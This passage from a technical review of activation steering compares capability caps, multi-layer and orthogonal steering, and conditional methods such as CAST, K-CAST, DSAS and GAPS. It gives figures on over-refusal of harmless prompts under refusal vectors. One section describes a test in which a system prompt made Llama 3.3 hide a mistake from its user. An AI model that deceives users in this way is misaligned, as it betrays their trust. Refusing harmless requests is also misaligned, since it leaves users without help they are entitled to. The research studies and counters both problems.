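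Four models, seven behaviours and two steering directions give 56 cases for each cap.

| Cap on capability loss | Cases with a nonzero coefficient | Passed the final test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The percentages leave out the cases where the procedure chose not to steer. Across all 56 cases, the 1-point cap produced a working setting in only 16%. The settings that failed at that cap mostly failed on abilities, since 23 of the 24 still changed the behaviour on new questions.

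Some of those failures are probably noise. If steering changes 5% of the answers on a 1,500-question test and corrects as many as it spoils, the confidence interval still extends to about 1.1 points below zero, so a harmless setting would fail a 1-point cap. A 3-point cap is more realistic for tests of this size, and a developer who needs a tighter cap will need more questions.

The cap limits damage only on the tests it is applied to. Raj took the settings chosen under the 3-point cap and ran two tests that had not been used to choose them. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.2 points on average. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next token, went up by 6.6%. The mathematics test had only 64 questions, and just 14 of the 56 individual drops were statistically clear, but the average drop is large enough to worry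 about. Stronger steering tended to harm text prediction more, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between relative strength and the loss in text prediction. A developer whose users need mathematics should apply the cap to a mathematics test as well.

The behaviour scores also came from multiple-choice questions, and they predicted the effect of steering on free text better for some behaviours than for others. A language model rated the free-text answers from 0 to 4. Sycophancy changed as intended, with an average rating of 1.35 under negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 under positive steering. For hallucination, steering in either direction raised the average from 1.86 to about 2.08.

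The procedure chooses the layer without testing the model's abilities, so it might miss a neighbouring layer that gives nearly the same behaviour change with less damage. The advantage is that the developer runs the ability tests at one layer instead of nine.

### One layer or several

Steering several layers often has a larger effect than steering one. In Wang and colleagues' Qwen model, adding the joy vector at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 raised the joy rating by 0.55, compared with 0.15 at layer 18 alone. But the vector was added at full strength at each of the four layers, so the total amount added was much larger. More layers don't always help. When LayerNavigator was used to choose layers in the smaller Llama model, the target answer's probability was 73.8% with one layer, 81.4% with two and 75.1% with three.

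Usually, each layer gets its own vector, computed from the activations there. Dang and Ngo instead use one direction for all layers. They compute a mean difference at every layer and keep the one with the highest average cosine similarity to the rest. They then steer only at layers where the average positive and average negative activations have opposite signs along that direction. This rule depends on where zero is, not on how far apart the averages are, so it skips a layer with averages of 1 and 5 but selects one with averages of −0.1 and 0.1.

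A developer can also recompute each vector after the previous injection, because a change at one layer alters the activations that later layers receive (*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, 2025). Suppose the gap between negative and positive examples at layer 14 is 6, and a vector added at layer 10 has already closed 4 of it. Adding the original layer-14 vector would overshoot by 4, whereas a recomputed vector would have length 2.

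Nguyen and colleagues tried recomputing the vectors and choosing the layers again after each injection. With TopoSteer's main version, this gave slightly worse results in 8 of 10 comparisons, by at most 2.4 points, and it needs a new pass over the examples for every layer. It may have failed to help because they reran the whole extraction with the earlier vectors in place. If the positive and negative texts both receive the same vector, most of it cancels when the developer subtracts one set of activations from the other. To correct the overshoot in the example, the developer would have to steer only the negative texts and compare them with unsteered positive ones.

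Several layers are also useful for steering several behaviours at once. In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) tried to steer five behaviours in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They first merged the five vectors into one, using weighted and unweighted sums and averages. With the merged vector, only myopia, a preference for immediate rewards, still moved substantially in the intended direction.

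They then added each vector at its own layer, from 11 to 15. Myopia and wealth seeking responded about as well as when steered alone, while agreeableness and anti-immigration views responded weakly and erratically. Sycophancy didn't respond, but its vector hadn't worked alone either. The combined steering lowered next-token accuracy by a couple of percentage points at coefficients of 1 and −1.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards separate layers, because van der Weij and colleagues tried 81 coefficients for them and only a few fixed combinations for the merged vector. *SYNC* (2026) accepts that separate layers work better, arguing that vectors at different layers interfere less with one another, but objects that searching for a layer for each behaviour takes a lot of computation.

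Baroudi and colleagues kept the search manageable by tuning one vector at a time. They fixed the layer and strength of a vector for transcribing speech, then searched for the best place to add a second one, for writing in the right alphabet. The second vector cut one model's character error rate for Russian from 91.4% to 62.2%, but slightly raised it for Arabic.

### Four techniques called orthogonal

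Papers use "orthogonal" for several techniques that have little in common beyond right angles.

| Technique | What it changes | What it is meant to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Removing overlap | The steering vector | A second behaviour |
| Removing main components | The steering vector | Variation unrelated to the behaviour |
| Key-orthogonal projection | A vector added inside attention | Attention to important tokens |
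| Rotation | The activation | The activation's length |

**Removing overlap.** Let y be the vector for one behaviour and u the vector for another that should stay as it is. The developer subtracts from y the part that points along u:

y′ = y − (y·u / u·u) u

For example, the vectors y = (3, 4) and u = (5, 0) have a cosine of 0.6. The formula gives y′ = (3, 4) − (15/25)(5, 0) = (0, 4). Adding y′ does not move the activation along u, but y′ is a fifth shorter than y.

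In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) removed the overlap between the vectors for two behaviours, which had a cosine of about 0.6. The first behaviour is giving up a correct answer because the user objects, and the second is correcting a wrong answer when shown evidence. A setting counted as selective if it didn't increase the first and improved both measures of the second. Removing the overlap raised the number of selective settings from 5 to 10 out of 36, although the number fell from 2 to 1 on Llama 3.1. If the three changes were independent coin flips, 4 or 5 settings would qualify by chance, so the gain is modest. The test covered only one multiple-choice benchmark.

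When the developer wants to add u and subtract y, cleaning both vectors may only rescale the result. In the example, u′ = (3.2, −2.4) and u′ − y′ = (3.2, −6.4), which is 1.6 times u − y = (2, −4), so the developer could have raised the coefficient instead. Cleaning has this rescaling effect whenever u and y have equal length.

Steering vectors at right angles also aren't guaranteed to act independently. Raj steered one behaviour while measuring another, and found that the cosine between their vectors had a correlation of only 0.29 with the side effect.

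**Removing main components.** Wang and colleagues find the two directions along which their whole data set varies most and subtract them from each emotion vector, to remove variation that all the samples share. This made no measurable difference. The cleaned vector raised the joy rating by 0.55 and the plain one by 0.57. The step also requires an extra PCA, and it deletes the behaviour if the behaviour is itself one of the largest sources of variation.

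**Key-orthogonal projection.** In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) steer inside the attention heads. Each head computes a query for the current token and a key for every token it can attend to. It attends most to the tokens whose keys have the largest dot product with the query. Adding λr to the query, where r is the steering vector and λ its strength, changes the score of a token with key k by an amount proportional to λ(r·k). Attention shifts only if this change differs between tokens, because the attention weights add up to 1. If r·k is lower for a price stated in the question than for filler words, steering pulls attention away from the price, and the model may answer that no price was given.

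Luo and colleagues find the directions in which the keys of heavily attended tokens differ most from those of other tokens, and remove only these directions from r, because removing every effect on attention would also remove the steering. They do this in the 20% of heads most at risk.

On Llama 3.1 8B, query steering without the projection cut the average over four ability tests from about 60% to 27%. With the projection, the average was 55% and the steering scores were almost the same, though the mathematics score still fell from 75.2% to 66.6%. Luo and colleagues steered every layer and chose the strengths by steering performance alone, so the damage without the projection is much greater than a developer who limits the loss of ability would accept. The projection method needs a sample of ordinary tasks to find the important tokens, and it applies only to vectors added to queries, not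 to those added to the residual stream.

**Rotation.** Adding a vector usually changes an activation's length, and when the activation gets longer, whatever later layers add to it has less relative weight. Rotation keeps the length fixed by turning the part of the activation that lies in a chosen plane and leaving the rest unchanged. If h = (3, 4, 12) and the plane is the first two coordinates, the part in the plane is (3, 4), which has length 5. Turning it to (5, 0) gives (5, 0, 12), which has length 13, the same as h. Adding 5 to the first coordinate of h instead would give a length of about 15.

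Dang and Ngo prove that their rotation preserves the activation's length. They say an earlier method, Angular Steering, does not, but the formula they print for it also preserves the length. That formula turns the part of the activation in the plane to a fixed angle, as in the example, whereas theirs turns it by a fixed angle. In their tests, perplexity stayed below the warning threshold at every angle in all eight models, while Angular Steering often exceeded it. Since both formulas preserve the length, the improvement must come from something else, perhaps from steering fewer layers.

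*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi et al., 2026) extends rotation to several traits. When a developer adds several vectors together, the longest dominates, and opposed ones partly cancel. In one model, the vectors for a concise tone and an expert tone had a cosine similarity of −0.45. ORBIT combines the rotation planes for all the traits into one subspace and makes a single rotation there, towards the traits that the current token lacks.

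Steering the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 toward two traits at once, such as empathy and humour, raised the average trait rating from 1.8 out of 10 to 2.5 with added vectors and 4.0 with ORBIT. Coherence fell from 93 out of 100 to 88 with added vectors and 89 with ORBIT. ORBIT's advantage was smaller for conversational tones, and with three tones at once, plain addition scored slightly higher on two of the three models. Accuracy on most ability tests stayed within 3 points of the unsteered model.

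Rotation alone had a limited effect on tokens that carried little of the trait. Ghasemi and colleagues got their strongest results by adding a small vector after the rotation, so the combined method no longer exactly preserves the activation's length.

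## Steering only when a condition is detected

A steering vector added to every prompt affects every answer, so a refusal vector makes the model decline harmless requests along with dangerous ones. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, measured this effect on Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter chat model built on Llama 3. The refusal vector raised refusals of harmful prompts from 19.3% to 98.0%, but also those of harmless prompts from 1.0% to 91.8%.

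Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), developed at the University of Pennsylvania and IBM Research, adds a gate, a rule that switches steering on or off according to the current activations. The behaviour vector v changes the output, like any steering vector, and the condition vector c represents the kind of prompt that should trigger steering.

### How CAST works

To compute the refusal vector, Lee and colleagues took 100 instructions from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary chatbot requests. They combined each instruction with 100 typical refusal openings and 100 compliant openings, which gave 10,000 contrastive pairs. They then averaged the activations over the opening, where the two texts in each pair differ.

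The condition vector comes from prompts without answers. For the harmful condition, a language model wrote 4,050 prompts, 90 for each of the 45 kinds of harm in the safety benchmark SORRY-Bench. Lee and colleagues paired each prompt with a random Alpaca instruction and averaged the activations over all the tokens in each prompt.

Both vectors come from PCA, computed separately at each layer. The paper's description fits pooled PCA, although the printed formula could also be read as centring each pair on its midpoint. If PCA returned a direction unrelated to the condition, no threshold would separate the training prompts, so the failure would show up in the threshold search.

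The steering rule is

h → h + g(h) αv, where g(h) = 1 if s(h) > θ, and 0 otherwise

Here s(h) is the cosine similarity between h and its projection onto c, and θ is a threshold. At some layers, the gate opens when s(h) < θ instead.

This score is simpler than it looks. The projection is p = (c·h / c·c) c, so h·p = (c·h)² / ‖c‖² and ‖p‖ = |c·h| / ‖c‖. Dividing gives

s(h) = h·p / (‖h‖ ‖p‖) = |c·h| / (‖h‖ ‖c‖) = |cos(h, c)|

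The score is the absolute cosine between the activation and the condition vector c, so it ignores the sign. If c = (1, 0), the activations (3, 4) and (−3, 4) both score 0.6. Ignoring the sign is convenient because PCA leaves the sign of c arbitrary. But if harmful prompts had a cosine of 0.3 and harmless ones −0.3, both would score 0.3, and the gate couldn't separate them even though the signed cosine would do so perfectly.

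CAST therefore needs the cosine to differ in magnitude between the two classes. It can differ even when both classes' cosines have the same sign, because the gate doesn't centre activations, and anything that all prompts share shifts both classes together. The harmful class may then have the smaller score, so the comparison must be able to run in either direction.

In practice, Lee and colleagues apply the tanh function to each coordinate of p before taking the cosine. Tanh hardly changes small numbers and keeps large ones between −1 and 1. The score is then no longer exactly the absolute cosine, but flipping the sign of every coordinate of the activation still leaves it unchanged.

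A grid search picks the layer, the threshold and whether steering triggers above or below that threshold. It scores every training prompt at each candidate layer and keeps the combination with the highest F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the share of harmful prompts that trigger steering and the share of triggering prompts that are harmful. Lee and colleagues say they search only the first half of the layers, although they use layer 15 of 24 for one model, Danube 3. They choose the layers and coefficient for the behaviour vector by hand.

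For Hermes 2 Pro, steering turns on when the score at layer 7 is below 0.048. It adds the refusal vectors at layer 15 and layers 17 to 24, with a coefficient of 1.7.

CAST checks the condition only once, while the model processes the prompt. If the condition holds, CAST steers every token of the answer. It therefore can't start steering when an answer turns harmful halfway through, or correct a wrong initial decision.

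### What the gate gains and what it costs

Lee and colleagues tested CAST on 450 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca, none of them used in training. Each cell gives the share of harmful prompts refused, then the share of harmless prompts refused.

| Model | Unsteered | Refusal vector on every prompt | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% / 1.0% | 98.0% / 91.8% | 83.3% / 2.4% |
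| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8% / 2.4% | 99.1% / 98.6% | 83.3% / 3.0% |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8% / 0.2% | 99.3% / 94.8% | 88.2% / 6.8% |
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8% / 0.0% | 100.0% / 96.4% | 90.7% / 2.2% |
| Danube 3 | 46.2% / 0.6% | 77.1% / 46.0% | 69.8% / 1.8% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% / 5.2% | 93.3% / 89.6% | 86.2% / 6.0% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7% / 3.0% | 84.4% / 80.6% | 86.7% / 3.2% |

With plain steering, Hermes 2 Pro refused 459 harmless prompts and 441 harmful ones. Conditional steering with CAST reduced these to 12 and 375. Compared with no steering, CAST led the model to refuse 288 more harmful prompts and 7 more harmless ones.

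The balance would be worse in ordinary use, where harmful prompts are rare. If 100 of 10,000 prompts were harmful and the same rates applied, CAST would refuse about 83 harmful prompts and 238 harmless ones, compared with 19 and 99 for the unsteered model. A false refusal rate of 2.4% is low for a test set but could still annoy many users.

### Rules built from several conditions

A developer may want a model to refuse particular topics instead of everything harmful. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite Alpaca prompts to be about sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning or health. For example, "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became a request for three aspects of copyright law. For each topic, they computed a condition vector from 700 prompts on that topic and 3,500 from the other four topics and the original prompts.

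An OR rule opens the gate if any of several conditions holds:

g(h) = 1 if s_hate > θ_hate or s_legal > θ_legal

Each condition can have its own layer and threshold, but false alarms accumulate across conditions. If two conditions each trigger wrongly on 3% of harmless prompts, and their errors are independent, at least one triggers wrongly on 5.9%. Rules can also subtract the refusal vector to make the model answer questions on a topic it normally declines. Lee and colleagues found that combining such rules with ones that add refusal made the added refusals less reliable.

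Reversing the comparison in a gate that opens for health questions makes it open for everything else, so a developer can build a health assistant that refuses all other questions. Every health question that the original gate missed then becomes a false refusal. The reversed rule also worked on topics absent from training, such as gambling and malware, because the gate only has to detect health questions.

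Restricting a model to one topic worked better when that topic was far from the others. Lee and colleagues measured this distance with a separate model that turns sentences into vectors. They found that restricting a model to hate speech blocked other topics more effectively than restricting it to legal opinions. This is because a prompt on a neighbouring topic can score nearly the same as a permitted one, and then no threshold can separate the two.

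### How far the results hold up

The settings don't transfer between models. For the harmful condition, the gate opens below 0.048 on Hermes 2 Pro, above 0.139 on the larger Qwen model and above 0.558 on Zephyr. A developer has to repeat the search for each model and each condition.

Lee and colleagues counted refusals crudely. An answer counted if a trained classifier flagged it or if it contained any phrase from a list that included "sorry", "illegal", "harm" and "consequences". An answer that helps with a crime and adds a warning would count as a refusal, so the refusal rates for harmful prompts are probably somewhat too high.

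The comparison with prompting is also weak. It covers only restricting a model to one topic, and the baseline prompt simply tells the model to answer questions on that topic and refuse the rest. CAST beat this baseline on most topics, but prompting did far better than steering vectors on AxBench, so a more careful prompt might close the gap. Lee and colleagues also didn't test a more direct alternative to CAST, a classifier that reads the prompt and returns a fixed refusal without any steering.

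The most serious weakness is that the harmless prompts were easy to recognise. A request to name two countries that use the euro has little in common with a request for insults. The training and test prompts also came from the same two sources, so the gate could do well by detecting the style of a data set.

Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *PatchBench*. They collected prompts that each model had answered harmfully. For each prompt, they generated 19 variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and ten harmless neighbours, half with the same structure as the harmful request and half with its key words. The table shows the share of harmful prompts refused, then the share of harmless neighbours refused.

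| Model | Unsteered | Refusal vector on every prompt | CAST | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.1% / 1.4% | 95.6% / 33.2% | 82.5% / 17.6% | 92.5% / 5.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2% / 0.8% | 89.9% / 36.8% | 67.5% / 8.6% | 73.2% / 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2% / 2.9% | 88.4% / 52.2% | 81.5% / 29.2% | 87.7% / 26.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% / 1.2% | 87.1% / 71.6% | 58.5% / 23.2% | 65.8% / 5.2% |

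CAST still made far fewer false refusals than plain steering, but it refused 9% to 29% of the harmless neighbours, compared with 2% to 7% of the harmless prompts in the original tests. AlphaSteer, which learns how to scale the refusal vector under a constraint meant to protect ordinary prompts, did better on both measures for all four models.

CAST preserved general knowledge better than AlphaSteer, losing 0.1 to 3.4 points of MMLU accuracy compared with 2.5 to 10.3. A small loss is expected if exam questions don't trigger CAST's steering, but this also makes MMLU a poor test for false refusals. On Llama 3.1, CAST lost only 0.07 points on MMLU while refusing 29% of the harmless neighbours.

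Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, used CAST as a baseline for a method that edits a small part of the weights. CAST's results varied widely across six models and five topics. For crime on Llama 3.1 8B, it refused 81.8% of harmful prompts and 1.8% of harmless ones. For crime on Llama 3.2 1B, it refused 48.6% of harmless prompts, exactly the same rate as unconditional steering, so it apparently steered on every prompt. For sexual content on Llama 3.2 3B, it refused only 9.8% of harmful prompts, so it probably rarely steered at all. A better search for settings might have fixed some of these cases, since researchers have less reason to tune a rival method than their own. The results still show that CAST can fail badly with poor settings.

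### K-CAST: comparing with stored examples

A single condition vector summarises a whole class of prompts, which loses information if the class consists of several separate clusters. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces K-CAST, which stores the activation of every training example instead. For a new prompt, K-CAST finds the k stored activations with the highest cosine similarity and takes a majority vote of their labels.

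Valentino and colleagues used conditional steering on logical arguments. Language models tend to judge an argument valid when its conclusion is believable, even if the conclusion doesn't follow. A negative coefficient improved accuracy on valid arguments and a positive one improved it on invalid arguments, so for some models no fixed coefficient helped. The researchers therefore used the condition check to choose the sign of the coefficient, and steering was always on. They adapted CAST in the same way, with one condition vector for valid arguments and another for invalid ones.

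On the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, accuracy rose from 77.8% without steering to 81.0% with CAST and 92.6% with K-CAST. On the Qwen 2.5 model of the same size, CAST raised accuracy from 85.3% to 85.9%, and K-CAST left it at 85.3%.

In the Llama result, the condition (whether the argument is valid) is also the answer to the question. If the neighbours' vote is usually right, steering may just push the model towards the answer the vote already gives. The gain would then show that the activations contain the answer, not that steering improved the model's reasoning. Comparing K-CAST's accuracy with that of the vote alone would settle this.

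### Letting the strength vary

CAST's gate is all or nothing, so two prompts just either side of the threshold get completely different treatment. DSAS (Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering) replaces the switch with the output of a probe, as Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, describe it:

h → h + α sigmoid(w·h + b) v

The model adds 0.9αv if the probe gives a probability of 0.9 that the unwanted behaviour is present, and 0.1αv if the probability is 0.1.

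A probe trained to detect a behaviour doesn't necessarily give the right strength for changing it. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, learn the strength directly:

h → h + (c·h + b) d

Here d is a steering vector of length 1, and its coefficient is c · h + b, where c is the "sensing vector" and b is an offset. If h = (2, 1), c = (0.5, −1) and b = 0.3, the coefficient is 1 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.3. The coefficient can be negative, and it differs between tokens and layers. Training adjusts c and b to make example answers more probable, while the model's weights and d stay fixed. Ten examples per task were enough for this training.

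Hsu and colleagues compared this method with DSAS and with a fixed coefficient on 11 tasks, such as reasoning step by step and writing C++ without being asked to. The table shows average accuracy when all three methods used the same directions, taken from trained classifiers.

| Model | Fixed coefficient | DSAS | Contextual steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.1% | 67.7% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.4% | 76.6% | 88.0% |
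| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8% | 75.4% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.3% | 49.0% | 58.9% |

DSAS did about as well as steering with a fixed coefficient. It is meant to avoid steering prompts that don't call for the target behaviour, and this test included none, so DSAS had little opportunity to do better.

Contextual steering added 34 points over a fixed coefficient on school mathematics and 22 on translation, but nothing on refusal, where the fixed coefficient already reached 95%. Tuning it took about three minutes per task on the Qwen model, compared with an hour for the fixed coefficient.

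Part of the gain comes from training rather than from the steering vector. Expanding the formula gives (I + dcᵀ)h + bd, where I is the identity matrix, so the method learns a small linear change to the activations, as some fine-tuning methods do. With random directions in place of d, contextual steering still averaged 47% to 72%, while a fixed coefficient reached at most 36%. Developers can treat this method as light fine-tuning along a known direction.

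### Choosing the tokens

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, check every token. They trained a probe on honest and dishonest replies and scaled its weight vector to length 1. Each token then has a position ρ along that direction, and the probe's decision boundary is at some value m. Tokens with ρ above m stay as they are. For a token below m, they tried two corrections:

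- **Target:** move the token to a fixed position s among the honest examples.
- **Mirror:** add 2α(m − ρ), which for α = 1 reflects the token across the boundary.

Suppose m = 1, s = 5 and α = 1. A token at −2 moves to 5 with the target method and to 4 with the mirror method. A token at 0.9 moves to 5 with the target method but only to 1.1 with the mirror method, so the mirror method barely changes tokens near the boundary. A token at 3 doesn't move with either method, which avoids the harm a fixed vector can do to text that already shows the behaviour.

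In the main test, a system prompt told the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 to hide a mistake from the user. Both methods restored much of the model's honesty, and so did adding a fixed vector to every token, but with different side effects. The fixed vector lowered scores on all three ability tests and caused the most repetition over a five-turn conversation, while the mirror method did the least damage on both measures.

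Llama lost ability when Herbster and colleagues used the target method to steer it toward honesty. Activations from neutral text, such as exam questions, fell near or below the probe's boundary, so the method steered tokens that had nothing to do with lying. The probe was trained only on honest and dishonest replies, which doesn't determine where other text will fall. Adding neutral text to the honest side of the training data might help, and the same precaution makes sense for any gate.

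### Choosing the dimensions as well

GAPS, from Fereidouni and colleagues, can be combined with CAST or DSAS. When the gate opens, those methods add the whole steering vector, while GAPS adds only the coordinates that pass two tests.

The separability test runs once, before deployment. For each coordinate, it computes the AUROC for telling undesired examples from desired ones. With N₁ and N₂ examples, a coordinate that carries no information has an AUROC that varies around 0.5 with standard deviation

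σ₀ = √((N₁ + N₂ + 1) / (12 N₁ N₂))

GAPS keeps a coordinate only if its AUROC is more than 7σ₀ from 0.5. With 700 examples of each kind, σ₀ is about 0.015, so the AUROC has to be below 0.39 or above 0.61.

GAPS runs the posterior test at every token. It models each coordinate's values with one bell curve for undesired text and another for desired text, and steers the coordinate only if its current value is more probable under the undesired curve. For example, if the undesired mean is 2, the desired mean is 0 and the spreads are equal, GAPS steers the coordinate only when its value is above 1.

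Fereidouni and colleagues tested this on prompts that tend to produce toxic continuations. For each method, they reported the lowest toxicity at any steering strength that raised perplexity by at most 5% and lowered the MMLU score by at most 3%.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 6.52% | 6.42% |
| CAST | 3.70% | 3.56% |
| CAST + GAPS | 2.14% | 2.12% |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 4.06% |
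| DSAS + GAPS | 0.48% | 2.32% |

Unlike the original, the "CAST" in this table checks every token, steers at a single layer and uses a mean difference as its steering vector. Neither CAST nor DSAS was clearly better on its own, since each had the lower toxicity on one of the models.

GAPS helped in all four combinations, and most of the improvement came from the posterior test. With DSAS on Qwen, the posterior test alone did better than the full method (1.86% against 2.32%). The gains were smaller when the task was to stop the model from mentioning a concept such as football or babies. CAST alone reduced mentions to 65% of the unsteered level on Gemma and 67% on Qwen, and adding GAPS reduced them to 49% and 61%.

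The 0.48% figure probably underestimates toxicity slightly, because Fereidouni and colleagues chose the cut-off of 7σ₀ on that same combination of model, task and method. But the choice made little difference, since cut-offs from 5σ₀ to 9σ₀ gave toxicity between 0.40% and 0.70%, far below the 3.52% of DSAS alone. The capability tests are a bigger weakness in the evidence because they used Wikipedia text and exam questions, which are easy to tell from toxic prompts. GAPS has not yet been tested on harmless text that resembles toxic text, the kind of test on which CAST did much worse.
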